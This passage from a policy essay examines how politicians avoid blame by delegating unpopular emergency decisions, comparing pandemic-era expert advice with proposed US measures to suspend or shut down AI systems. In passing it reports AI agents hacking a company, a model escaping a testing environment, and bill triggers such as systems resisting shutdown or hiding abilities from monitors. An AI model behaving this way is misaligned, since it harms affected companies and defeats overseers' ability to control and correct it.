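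Both verdicts came after thousands of deaths, with hindsight that ministers lacked when they made their decisions. If the virus had turned out to be mild, a minister who waited would have looked sensible, and one who closed the schools would have faced hard questions. The Swedish commission also mentioned protests against new lockdowns in several countries, some of them violent. As late as October 2020, Johnson was asking what the government would achieve by "smashing up the economy" if it might have to do so repeatedly.

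As the earlier arithmetic showed, a penalty for inaction can make delegating more attractive, but politicians can't easily blame an expert body for doing too little. Representatives who lost a base could say that they had been unable to stop the commission. When an expert body does too little, voters can ask why politicians didn't do more, and Swedish ministers could have done more. To make the excuse believable, they would have had to give up the power to act on their own, which would be reckless in an epidemic.

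Experts and politicians can also wait for each other to act. John Edmunds, one of the British modellers, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March 2020 because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were relying on the scientists to tell them what was necessary, while some of the scientists were guessing what ministers would accept, so each group could later blame the other with some justification.

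### What happened to the experts

British scientists took a good deal of blame for decisions they had no power to make. In June 2021 two men assaulted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, testified that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that the police had asked the family to move out for a few days. Devi Sridhar, an unpaid adviser to the Scottish government, received death threats and does not know whether she would serve again.

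Hallett thinks that ministers' talk of following the science might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. Her suspicion is reasonable but hard to prove, because some of these scientists were also constantly on television and were the subject of conspiracy theories. Some experts got into trouble through their own conduct. In *When experts break the rules*, Resodihardjo and Copeland study three British cases of experts who broke the instruction to stay at home.

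The Loop's *Covid-19 has been a double-edged sword for experts* cites a poll in 140 countries in which 72 percent of people trusted scientists, but concludes that opinion about experts has become polarised. This makes experts less useful to politicians who want to avoid blame, because voters who distrust an adviser are unlikely to forgive a minister for listening to him.

Public health agencies also lost powers. The British government effectively abolished Public Health England and replaced it with a new agency in October 2021. Public Health England's annual budget before the pandemic had been £287 million, and Hallett found that a lack of resources had limited its work. Ministers who blamed the agency for being unprepared would therefore have been blaming it partly for governments' funding decisions. In Northern Ireland, the health department took over several of the Public Health Agency's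 functions in April 2020 because of concerns about the agency's daily death figures. Hallett has since recommended that Northern Ireland's chief medical officer give up managerial duties and become an independent adviser. Sweden's commission recommended that the government no longer rely solely on the Public Health Agency for advice in a pandemic.

All these changes had practical reasons and were not simply punishment. Still, a permanent agency has staff, a budget and powers to lose, whereas a base-closure commission had finished its work by the time most of the bases closed. An agency's leaders may therefore be less willing to take responsibility for an unpopular decision. Individual scientists can refuse altogether, and Van-Tam fears that many will in another pandemic. Hallett recommended paying outside advisers for time away from their regular jobs and giving them access to support services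 and security advice.

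## Which AI emergency measures are proposed, who would decide and who would pay

An AI emergency measure is a government order that quickly suspends or restricts the development or use of AI systems because of a serious danger. Unlike a lockdown, which disrupts life for nearly everyone, it might affect only one company. Members of Congress took more interest in the idea in the summer of 2026, after AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. (Agents are programs that carry out tasks without human supervision.) WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that by mid-September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The heads of several leading AI companies were also calling for slower development.

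Three bills introduced in Congress that year would let the government stop some AI work. They differ in who would decide and whether legislators would vote on a particular stoppage.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Congress, by passing the bill |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | The bill becoming law |
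| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No fixed limit | Until a new department has set rules |
| Who can end it | The secretary or a federal court | The secretary or a federal court | The new department |
| Vote in Congress on the stoppage | None | None | The vote on the bill itself |

### Orders against one company

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work on a frontier model. Here, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An order could stop the company from developing the model, offering it to customers or using it internally.

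The secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

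Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. It takes effect at once and requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The secretary normally has to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The company has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order. The final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 more days, until July 14. The secretary can keep renewing it with a new finding each time.

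Until there is a final order, the company can go to court only to argue that the law is unconstitutional. After that, a federal court in Washington can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government. The secretary must justify the order at the hearing, which is run by the secretary or an officer the secretary picks. The quickest way to end an order would therefore usually be to persuade the secretary. The secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed or the company has met its conditions.

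Congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days, but Congress would not vote on it. To overturn it, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Voters could trace to their representative only the vote that created the secretary's power, which might have taken place years earlier, with no particular company in mind.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety practices, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The organization could not itself stop the model, so its position would resemble that of Britain's scientific advisers during the pandemic. But the duty to refer would make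 it harder for a secretary to claim later that nobody had given a warning.

A different problem is that the president can fire the secretary at will. In June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had barred government use of Anthropic after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, who helped design the administration's AI plan, asked whether the government should be able to destroy a law-abiding company "because it feels like it".

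The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this worry because it would be the only law under which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still act under other laws for other reasons, though, and a secretary who wanted to punish a company might find a risk where a neutral person would not. Preventing such abuse is a reason to make the decision maker independent, separate from any wish to avoid blame.

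Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a simpler procedure. It would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their most expensive AI systems to keep the technical ability to shut those systems down. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to shut its systems down. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

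This power would apply only after an incident, which could be an AI system killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million of economic damage through behaviour that nobody intended. An incident that had not yet hurt anyone could also qualify, such as a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

Incidents during structured testing do not count under the bill, and this exception could cause disputes. The week before the bill was introduced, an OpenAI model broke out of a testing environment. A company in that position might claim that everything its model did after escaping was still part of the test.

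Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order, so unless it was overturned, it could last until the secretary lifted it.

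The secretary would have to report to Congress, which again would not vote. The company would have to tell users, where practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. Users would then know that they had lost a service and that the government was responsible, which are the first two links in Arnold's chain. They would still have no roll call showing that their own representative had chosen to shut it down.

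Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. In August, Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made it urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). But Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should not rush AI legislation, and the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they become law first.

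### A pause imposed by Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress itself to order a halt. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human abilities or could overpower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

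The pause would begin with the law, so no official would have to decide that an emergency existed. Its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up a department, hire experts and write the rules. The FRONTIER Act gives a new office inside an existing department 180 days to issue its first rules, so an entirely new department would probably need longer.

A vote for this bill would be a vote for the pause, and opponents could use that vote against any member who cast it. Members could later blame the department for taking too long or for refusing to approve a popular product, but they could not plausibly say that someone else had started the pause.

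It is less clear which systems the bill would stop. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. That test is much harder to meet, so the ban would cover fewer systems.

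Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but he pointed to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. A strict regulator might decide that some products people already use have these abilities, so a bill aimed mainly at future systems could also ban existing ones.

The bill has made no progress since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino (2026), *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders's declaration, made in a speech on December 2, had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

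President Trump could still veto a pause, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". While he is in office, members might vote for a pause without expecting it to happen, much as some members cast protest votes against base closures. Voters could not easily distinguish these members from those who sincerely wanted a pause, because both would vote the same way.

### Commissions without emergency powers

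Several people have proposed commissions or committees on AI that would study problems and recommend laws, but not order anyone to stop. The most detailed plan comes from Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes their Economy of the Future Commission Act, which is mainly about how AI will affect work. Party leaders in Congress would appoint ten of the commission's members from the House and Senate, who would then choose others, including outside experts on AI, education, retraining and taxation.

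This commission would have seven months from the law's passage to report on expected changes to jobs, and thirteen months to deliver its recommendations to Congress. That schedule is reasonable for a study of the labour market but far too slow for an emergency. The commission would only advise, so members of Congress would still have to vote for anything painful.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the commerce secretary, proposes a commission that would deal with dangerous AI more directly. Members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts would sit on it and make a first report within six months. Among other questions, they would consider what emergency action the government can take in the meantime. The commission would therefore help Congress decide who should have emergency powers,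 but would not hold them itself.

Baird's main precedent is the commission on the September 11 attacks. She also describes a private task force, convened by a foundation she used to run, that within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began carrying out its recommendations before the official commission had finished. This is a good reason to think that experts can produce useful advice quickly, but it is weaker evidence about restrictions on AI, because the burden of sharing intelligence fell mostly on government agencies, while the burden of an AI pause would fall on companies and possibly on the public.

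Baird, writing in late October 2026, hopes that a new Congress will be ready to act by the spring of 2027. Congress would have had to create the commission almost immediately to meet that date. If it does so in January, the first report will be due in July. Baird argues that the government should require safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the report.

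The Center for American Progress, the Washington think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has called for a different body. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint select committee to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. Such a committee has members from both houses, so it can bring together people who normally work in separate committees. But because its members are elected legislators, they could not blame outsiders for an unpopular recommendation.

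The Sanders and Casar bill also includes an advisory board of scientists, but the new department would make the decisions. None of these bodies would be a binding commission like the ones that closed military bases.

### When one company has to stop

Who would lose from an emergency measure depends mainly on what the government stops. The temporary block on Anthropic's new models affected one company's products, and its customers could presumably keep using older models or switch to another provider.

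Suppose a company has 40 million American customers who each pay $20 a month. The government orders it to stop offering its only model, and three-quarters of the customers switch to competitors that charge the same. The company loses $800 million a month in revenue, and its competitors gain $600 million. Its investors lose heavily, though those who also own shares in the competitors recover some of their losses. Most users lose a familiar product and have to spend time learning another.

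Employers that use the model only to draft emails could switch as easily as anyone else. Those that have built their own products on it would have more trouble, because a replacement might behave differently and need months of testing. A FRONTIER Act order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, so these employers could not avoid the order by making small changes to the model.

The company's staff could lose their jobs, but they probably work in a few cities, and competitors might hire some of them. Districts with data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, might lose little if a competitor rented the same computers. A data centre designed for one company would be harder to rent to another.

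The costs are therefore concentrated. Most members of Congress would have few constituents who lost much, so a majority would be unaffected, as with base closures. But the company would still have money, and it could ask its millions of users across the country to complain, which a base town could not do.

The company might also prefer to disobey. Under the FRONTIER Act it could be fined up to $10 million for each day of a violation, but the company in this example earns about $27 million a day, so on those figures it could pay the fine and still make money. The bill's criminal penalties, which include up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an order, would probably deter it more than the fine.

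### When all the leading companies stop training

A pause on training the most capable AI systems would leave existing ones running, so users and employers would lose only the improvements they would otherwise have received. This loss would be broad but hard to notice, and few people get angry about a product they have never seen. An employer that had planned its next few years around better AI would notice sooner.

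Investors would notice at once, because the share prices of AI companies depend on expected growth. Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, a stake he estimates would be worth $7 trillion, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). That implies a total value of about $14 trillion. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from a politician promoting his own proposal.

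If a pause reduced that value by 10 percent, shareholders would lose $1.4 trillion, or more than $4,000 for every American. That average is misleading because rich people own far more shares than others and some owners live abroad. But many people, spread across every district, own shares through pension funds and retirement accounts. A small fall in AI shares would mostly hurt wealthy investors and the companies' staff. If a crash spread to the rest of the stock market, the pause would have broad costs.

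Workers would have conflicting interests. A pause would threaten the jobs of people who train AI systems, make chips for them or build data centres, but people who fear that AI will replace them might welcome the delay. A 2025 report from Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and anyone who believes that has a reason to see a pause as protection.

Districts that already have data centres could keep most of their business, since people would still use existing systems. Those waiting for new ones could lose construction work and expected tax revenue. Some of their residents would be relieved. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* found that 53 percent of Americans are very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects.

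A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would affect these districts more directly, by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its costs would be much more concentrated than those of a general pause, because they would fall first on the places where companies had planned to build.

### When people lose systems they already use

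Shutting down the systems people already rely on would spread the costs much further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 million Americans use AI at work and that it saves each of them an hour a week, worth $40. Losing it would cost $2.4 billion a week, or about $5.5 million per congressional district. If users were spread evenly, each district would have about 138,000 of them, so there would be no majority of unaffected districts.

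The loss of $40 a week is small for each worker, but it would be much more visible than the cost of a tariff. People would open a program in the morning and find that it no longer worked. Those who use AI outside work, for example to translate letters or get help with homework, would notice too.

Some employers would lose far more than the average. A firm that had replaced half its customer service staff with AI could not rehire them in a day, and its remaining workers would have to handle the backlog. Other workers might lose shifts because their employer could not operate normally, while a few might gain hours doing by hand what a computer used to do.

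Investors would lose current income as well as expected growth. Data centres would stand partly idle, which would hurt their suppliers and perhaps local tax revenue. The most serious harm could come from disruption at hospitals, power companies or banks that depended on AI without a good backup. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It also suggests requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of a system.

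Under both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, each shutdown order from a secretary would have to concern a particular company, so stopping every leading system would take several orders, each with its own justification. This would matter if people found a dangerous flaw in one company's model and suspected, but could not yet show, that the other companies' models had it too.

The burden of an order against one company can still be widespread. If most hospitals used the same model and could not replace it quickly, an order against its developer would affect patients in nearly every district. How far the burden spreads depends mainly on how easily users can switch. In the earlier example most of them could, but not if the government also stopped the competitors.

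Cost also affects how far a secretary could reasonably go. An unintended $100 million loss is enough for an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but in the example of the 60 million workers, a complete shutdown would cost that much in about seven hours. The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, so a secretary might begin by slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. A complete shutdown would be easier to justify if the system seemed likely to do much more damage, but the secretary might have to judge that before anyone could prove it.

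## Whether a commission could carry the blame for an AI emergency measure

None of the main AI bills of 2026 would create a binding commission, so testing the idea requires an invented one. Suppose Congress set up a board of seven outside experts with the power to order AI companies to stop training or offering dangerous systems. An order would take effect at once and stand unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within 45 days. The argument that this board would protect legislators from blame has five premises:

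1. Voters would blame legislators for the losses that an order caused.
2. Most legislators would want dangerous systems stopped anyway.
3. Members whose constituents lost something could vote against an order without defeating it.
4. Voters would not punish members for having created the board.
5. Legislators would have no easier way to make someone else take the blame.

Congress has never run such a board, so any answer is partly an inference from polls, the 2026 elections and older commissions.

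### Whether restrictions would be unpopular

Restricting AI was popular in the autumn of 2026. In late September, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In another September survey, 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

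Voters also supported specific measures. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar plan to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while 25 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A progressive firm ran the first poll and an advocacy group published the second, but academic research has found similar preferences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States, in which people generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation by companies.

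People can give these answers without expecting to lose anything. When pollsters did mention a drawback, it was remote. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly even if that delayed breakthroughs. A delayed breakthrough is a real loss, but nobody can tell which medicine arrived late or who needed it.

The clearest figure on a household cost is about building AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which only 12 percent would support a data centre if it raised monthly energy prices by $50. This reluctance to pay currently helps opponents of AI, but it could just as easily work against an emergency measure that cost the same households $50 a month, though this is an inference from a question about data centres.

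A real pause would also force people to choose between two things they want, which a poll does not require. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few Americans want to stop AI completely and most would rather slow it down, but most also think the country must develop AI faster than China does.

The amount of blame to avoid probably depends on what the board stops. If it stopped only the training of new systems, few voters would notice a loss. Members would then have more credit to claim than blame to avoid (B would be larger than C in the earlier arithmetic), and handing the decision to a board would give away that credit with no benefit to them. Shutting down systems already in use would likely draw more blame. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48 percent of voters were using AI at least monthly in December 2025, and some of them would surely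 feel differently about an off switch once it had been used. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, found that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. A shutdown that disrupts work this week to prevent a catastrophe next year would reverse those priorities.

The November elections are the best evidence that AI can affect votes, though much of that evidence is about data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same poll as covering AI and data centres together, and says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. That may read too much into the poll, since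 a person can object to a nearby data centre without wanting an AI system shut down.

The exit poll also looks odd beside a September New York Times/Siena poll in which, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), less than 1 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The two figures could both be right, because an issue can matter to many voters who wouldn't name it as the most important.

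On the day of the midterms, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Some of these voters knowingly gave up tax revenue they expected. In polling earlier in the year, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than hurt it, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But their towns had never received this money, and if voters have a negativity bias, giving it up should hurt less than losing a service they use every day.

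### A president who calls the danger a hoax

Congress could agree to close bases because most members thought some closures were necessary. There is no such agreement about AI. Sanders has declared it a national emergency. But in September Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and promised that AI's opponents would not stop it during his term, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "SICK conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance has also rejected tighter controls, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

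The split does not follow party lines closely. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff", and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. It also notes that Trump had previously favoured kill switches. Speaker Mike Johnson interpreted the president's posts mildly, saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A person can believe that and still want someone to be able to shut down a system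 that is breaking into a hospital's computers.

Members may agree that somebody should have the power to stop a dangerous system but disagree about whether one exists. That could make the board easier to create, since a sceptic can vote for a power that he expects nobody to use. It would also make the board's first order harder to defend, because the same sceptic would probably consider it a false alarm.

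The president's view matters more than any one member's. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, creating the board against Trump's wishes would require about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Representative Lori Trahan is already considering whether to go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which would make those Republican votes harder to find.

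Even if Trump let the board exist, its orders would be easy to overturn. The default rule protected the base-closure lists because the president wanted the bases closed and would have vetoed a resolution of disapproval. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would sign one, so opponents would need only a simple majority in each house (assuming the law exempted the resolution from a Senate filibuster).

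Sceptics could also attack the experts. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether he was coordinating with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Any board that included AI safety researchers would presumably face the same accusation. But 39 percent of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a board independent of both might start with some goodwill.

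### Protest votes when every district loses

If an order affected only one company, members of Congress with that company's offices in their districts could oppose it as loudly as they liked, just as members whose districts lost a military base did.

If an order hurt every district, some members of Congress would still have to vote to keep it. With the president's support, 34 senators would be enough, and the order would stand even if the other 66 senators and all 435 representatives voted against it. Only about a third of senators face election every two years, so the 34 could all be senators with several years left in their terms, which would give voters' anger time to fade.

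Safe protest votes are possible under this arithmetic, but senators might not arrange them. They would face another collective dilemma, because each of the 34 would prefer that somebody else cast the unpopular vote. Without the president's support, about half the members of at least one house would have to defend the order in public, and protest votes would no longer be safe.

Members of Congress would at least be more believable about an AI shutdown than they were about their own pay in 1989. Voters would have little reason to suspect a representative of secretly profiting from a shutdown that had closed half the offices in her district, although they might ask why she had not tried to stop it sooner.

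Congress could also time the vote so that it had no effect. If an order lasted 30 days and members had 45 days to reject it, the House could wait until the order had expired and then condemn it by a huge margin. The House did much the same with its pay raise in 1987, and the tactic worked once but then helped to discredit the procedure.

### From the shutdown back to the roll call

AI companies could easily attack the legislators who created the board by paying for advertisements that tell voters their representative voted for the people who switched off their software. According to the Hindustan Times, the industry's political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, though they generally favoured one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. Spending in one-sided races is weak evidence of whether the money could defeat an incumbent, because the favoured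 candidate would probably have won anyway. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates in November.

The industry's spending is divided partly because the companies want different things. Anthropic, for example, has proposed stricter rules than most of its rivals. An order against a single company might preserve or even deepen this division, since competitors would gain customers. An order that stopped all of them would give them a shared reason to fight it, and their money would be much more dangerous to members if they spent it together.

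The industry's critics have already traced a harm to a legislator's vote. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers. Pete Maysmith, who runs the League of Conservation Voters, said that opponents argued about this "extensively" during the race and that it helped Sherrod Brown beat Husted. Maysmith has an interest in saying so, and Republicans lost in many places that year for other reasons. Survey research published in Talking Points Memo found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after adjusting for party and ideology. But most Republicans who told CBS News that they didn't want a data centre nearby still voted Republican.

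Whether or not it changed the result, the Ohio campaign linked a vote on taxes to the effects of buildings that private companies chose to put up. The link between a vote for an emergency board and the board's own order would be more direct. The Federal Reserve's defenders in Congress could at least say that an earlier Congress had created it decades before. If Congress created an emergency board in 2027 and the board shut something down in 2028, every House member who had voted to create it and was seeking another term would be on the ballot that November.

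Opponents could use a vote against the board in the same way. If an AI system killed people after a member had voted to leave nobody in charge of stopping it, an opponent could explain that vote in an even shorter advertisement. Because 64 percent of adults think AI is moving too fast, voting against a board may currently be riskier than voting for one.

Some losses would be harder to trace to an order than others. On the day of Trump's posts in September, anxiety about AI contributed to a fall in stock markets, although no government had ordered anyone to stop. An investor who lost money after an order could blame either the board or the danger that had led to the order. Workers who found a program missing in the morning would know that the order was the cause.

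Legislators therefore probably could not hide their part in creating the board. They would be protected only if voters accepted that the order was necessary, or saw the board that gave it as more responsible than the legislators who allowed it. The laboratory experiments support the second possibility, but the players in them saw no advertisements.

### Other people to blame

Trump has made himself an obvious target for blame by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already has one. If an AI system did serious harm, he would find it difficult to argue that preventing it was someone else's job. In the poll the Los Angeles Times reported, 67 percent already disapproved of his handling of AI. If voters simply punished the president's party, congressional Democrats would avoid blame without a commission. Congressional Republicans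 have more need of one, but they would have to defy Trump to get it.

AI companies could also take the blame. Gallup (2026) reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI. Balara (2026) found that 54 percent of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, while 51 percent thought the federal government should. Being responsible for regulation isn't the same as being to blame for a shutdown, but after an order against one model, a legislator could plausibly tell constituents that the company should not have sold them something dangerous. A company could also stop voluntarily. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, and if companies did so, voters would have no government order to be angry about.

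Finally, Congress could leave the decision to a cabinet secretary, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would. This would give members most of the protection from blame that a commission would, without having to find seven experts whom both parties can accept.

What Democrats do with their new majorities may show whether they care more about avoiding blame or about having somebody use emergency powers. If they mainly want to avoid blame, they should give the powers to Trump's secretaries, who would then answer for using them too much or too little. An independent commission that Trump doesn't control makes more sense if they want the powers used, which has little to do with blame.

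So far, members have seemed more interested in getting credit for work on AI than in avoiding blame. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. Legislators don't usually fight to keep a subject they expect to be blamed for. Still, investigating technology companies doesn't disrupt voters' lives, and these leaders might be happy to share the work once it involved ordering shutdowns.

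### How the board's rules would move the blame

Congress could improve the board's chances by limiting it to orders against named companies. This keeps the losses concentrated and gives voters a company to be angry with, but it also invites suspicion that officials are punishing an enemy or helping its competitors. When several companies' systems have the same flaw, a package rule might help. Congress would have to accept or reject all the orders together, so no company's friends could rescue it alone. But a longer list would leave fewer unaffected members of Congress to defend the package.

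Fixing the trigger in advance would also let members of Congress vote on the conditions for a shutdown before they knew which company would meet them, much as they voted for the base-closure commission before seeing a list of bases. But an automatic trigger, like the die in the Zurich experiment, might draw less blame away from Congress than a person would. Legislators, at least, would be better off with a written trigger that takes effect only when the board certifies that a system has met it.

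Legislators who wanted to avoid blame would also be tempted to set the trigger too late. If the board can act only after a system has killed ten people, everyone will understand why it acted. If it acts earlier and succeeds, voters see the shutdown but not the deaths it prevented. The trigger that is easiest to defend in an election is therefore likely to prevent less harm.

Compensation could make an order less painful. In the earlier example of 60 million workers who each lose $40 a week, a four-week shutdown would cost each of them $160. Full repayment would cost $9.6 billion, or about $28 per American. People would notice losing $160 but probably not $28, at least if the government borrowed the money. Congress would need to approve the funds in advance, as it eventually did for base closures, or members would face a recorded vote during the crisis.

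How easily compensation can be defended also depends on who receives it. Payments to hospitals that had to bring back extra staff would be easy to defend, but paying the developer of the dangerous system would give it less reason to be careful and would look terrible in a campaign advertisement. Husted's opponents made an issue of tax breaks even though nobody had accused the companies receiving them of endangering the public.

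A standing board could respond within hours, and the vote that created it would become less prominent with time. But its opponents could campaign against it for years before it did anything, as opponents of the Medicare payment board did. The president could also refuse to nominate anyone to it. Congressional leaders could not then choose the members themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who exercise executive power.

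For an emergency, a standing board whose powers take effect only when a trigger is met seems better than one Congress creates during the crisis, both for acting quickly and for shielding members from blame. A board created during the crisis would avoid years of hostile campaigning, and frightened members might approve it quickly. But they would already know which companies and constituents stood to lose, so voting to create the board would amount to voting for the shutdown. The base-closure commissions could be temporary because closing bases was not urgent.

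### The best case for and against

Supporters of a commission can argue that legislators should create one while restrictions are still popular, because polls taken before anyone has lost anything are a poor guide to opinion in the second week of a shutdown. Legislators who vote for a commission in 2027 could claim credit for acting on AI and leave any painful orders to the commission, much as Congress did with the Clean Air Act of 1970. On this view, the commission would take most of the blame. It might also act sooner than a secretary worried about the next election.

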